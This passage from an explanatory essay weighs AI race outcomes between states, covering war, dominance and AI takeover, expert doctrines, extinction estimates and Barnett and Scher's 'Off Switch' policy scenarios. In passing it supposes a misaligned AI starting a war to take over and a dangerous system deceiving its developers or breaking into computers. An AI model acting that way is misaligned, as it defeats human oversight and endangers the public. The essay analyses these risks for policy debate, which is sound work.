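In the third case, the country reduces the chance of war by giving up its lead, but the closer race leaves less time for safety. The combined chance of war or takeover rises above its starting level, to 0.46. The move is worthwhile only if the chance of takeover without war stays below about 0.38. The gain is much larger in the last case because the same change reduces each danger, as an agreement that slowed every contestant might.

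The example assumes that the endings come in a fixed order and never overlap, but a misaligned AI could start a war to take over, or a country could dominate its rivals and then lose control of its AI. If the danger of takeover instead came before the danger of war, halving the chance of war would leave the chance of takeover unchanged at 0.3, though it would still make dominance more likely. "No winner" also covers very different outcomes, including a verified agreement, a tense balance and a slow handover of decisions to machines.

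### Why experts expect different endings

Many disagreements about the race come from different assumptions about these conditions. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three groups. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to automate its own research within a few years and give the first country to build superintelligence an overwhelming advantage. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of AI but don't expect anyone to solve alignment in time. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work people do now without ending the system of separate states or causing human extinction.

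The first two groups disagree mainly about whether people will learn to control superintelligence before they build it. In the worked example, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 0.1 if there is no war would give takeover a total probability of 0.08 and dominance 0.43. Someone who puts that chance at 0.9, but agrees with the first person about everything else, would give takeover 0.72 and dominance 0.05.

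Real estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction vary just as widely. Those listed by Amadori and colleagues range from zero for Yann LeCun to more than 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, says 50 per cent. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent also includes deliberate misuse. Nobody can calculate these numbers from past cases, so they are best read as summaries of what each person believes about alignment and speed.

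The believers in dominance also rely on several claims that they rarely separate. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz lists four:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- American dominance of this kind would be good.
- The United States could achieve it in the present situation, soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing is still the best choice after rivals have reacted to it.

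Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted. If a race produced no decisive advantage, progress might stall, or the two sides might settle into a stand-off with proxy wars, any of which could grow into a larger war. The United States might also gain enough of a lead to win a war, but only with great losses. An AI takeover could still happen even if neither country could dominate, because an AI could badly damage civilisation without being able to make one country's values prevail.

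*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, identifies three related disagreements about whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower, uneven gains, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to beat the United States to the most advanced AI. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. A policy suited to one can be dangerous in another. For example, racing for a lasting advantage makes little sense if rivals can copy each breakthrough within months.

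Barnett and Scher compare four policy scenarios. In the one they prefer, governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and later use it to halt advanced AI development. In the others, the United States runs a national project to win the race, governments leave companies mostly alone, or rivals hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers, including lock-in, in which a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

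| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No policy scores low on every risk, and the national project reduces misuse partly by concentrating power. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they make the halt look somewhat better than it might be in practice. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but they rated its risks as low on the assumption that it works. If one country secretly broke the halt, it could leave the others far behind, with little time to respond.

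The ratings also depend on assumptions that Barnett and Scher list, including that alignment is hard and that AI will go from human level to superhuman in less than a decade. If alignment were easy, the national project's risk of losing control would fall, but its risks of war and lock-in would remain. If defences against biological weapons were much better than they expect, light regulation would look safer. Someone who shares their view of politics may therefore still reject their conclusion because they disagree about the technology.

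### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer the most direct challenge to the idea that speed decides everything. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research. But they argue that the pace of change in society depends more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. AI might discover a drug in days, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that were transformative but still "normal".

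They criticise AI executives who think superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles, as well as critics who share that assumption and want to slow AI down. They also reject treating existing institutions as fixed. In their view, society should reform its institutions and become resilient enough to withstand failures and attacks, instead of relying mainly on alignment. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a policy that works only if a few companies or countries hold them would not be enough.

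If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a country would find it much harder to turn better AI into dominance. A laggard would have time to catch up, and would have less reason to think that it must attack now or lose forever. Their evidence includes tests in which AI agents tried to conduct open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like these and on tasks with answers that are easy to check. The poor results on judging safety proposals fit this pattern. But the tests can't show how long the gap will last, and the researchers plan to repeat them with newer models.

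Their argument is strongest against a quick victory by one country and weaker against the other endings. A dangerous system inside an AI company can deceive its developers or break into computers before hospitals or factories have changed. A war could also begin because a government believes its rival is about to win, even if slow institutions would have prevented that victory.

Competition can also remove the obstacles that slow change, as when armies drop human approval to keep up with their rivals. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want some institutions, such as those that test drugs, to move faster. Such reforms could do a great deal of good, but pressure to move faster could also remove checks that keep a dangerous system from spreading.

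Governments may have to choose a policy before they know who is right about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may clear only after relations between countries have broken down or someone has built an AI that no one can control. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch partly addresses this problem, because countries could build the means to stop AI development without first agreeing that they should stop it. Building it would take months or more, so a government that waited for proof of danger might run out of time. But the system would also give someone the power to monitor and shut down computing around the world. Barnett and Scher accept that people could abuse this power for authoritarian ends, and think careful design and enforcement by many countries could reduce the risk.
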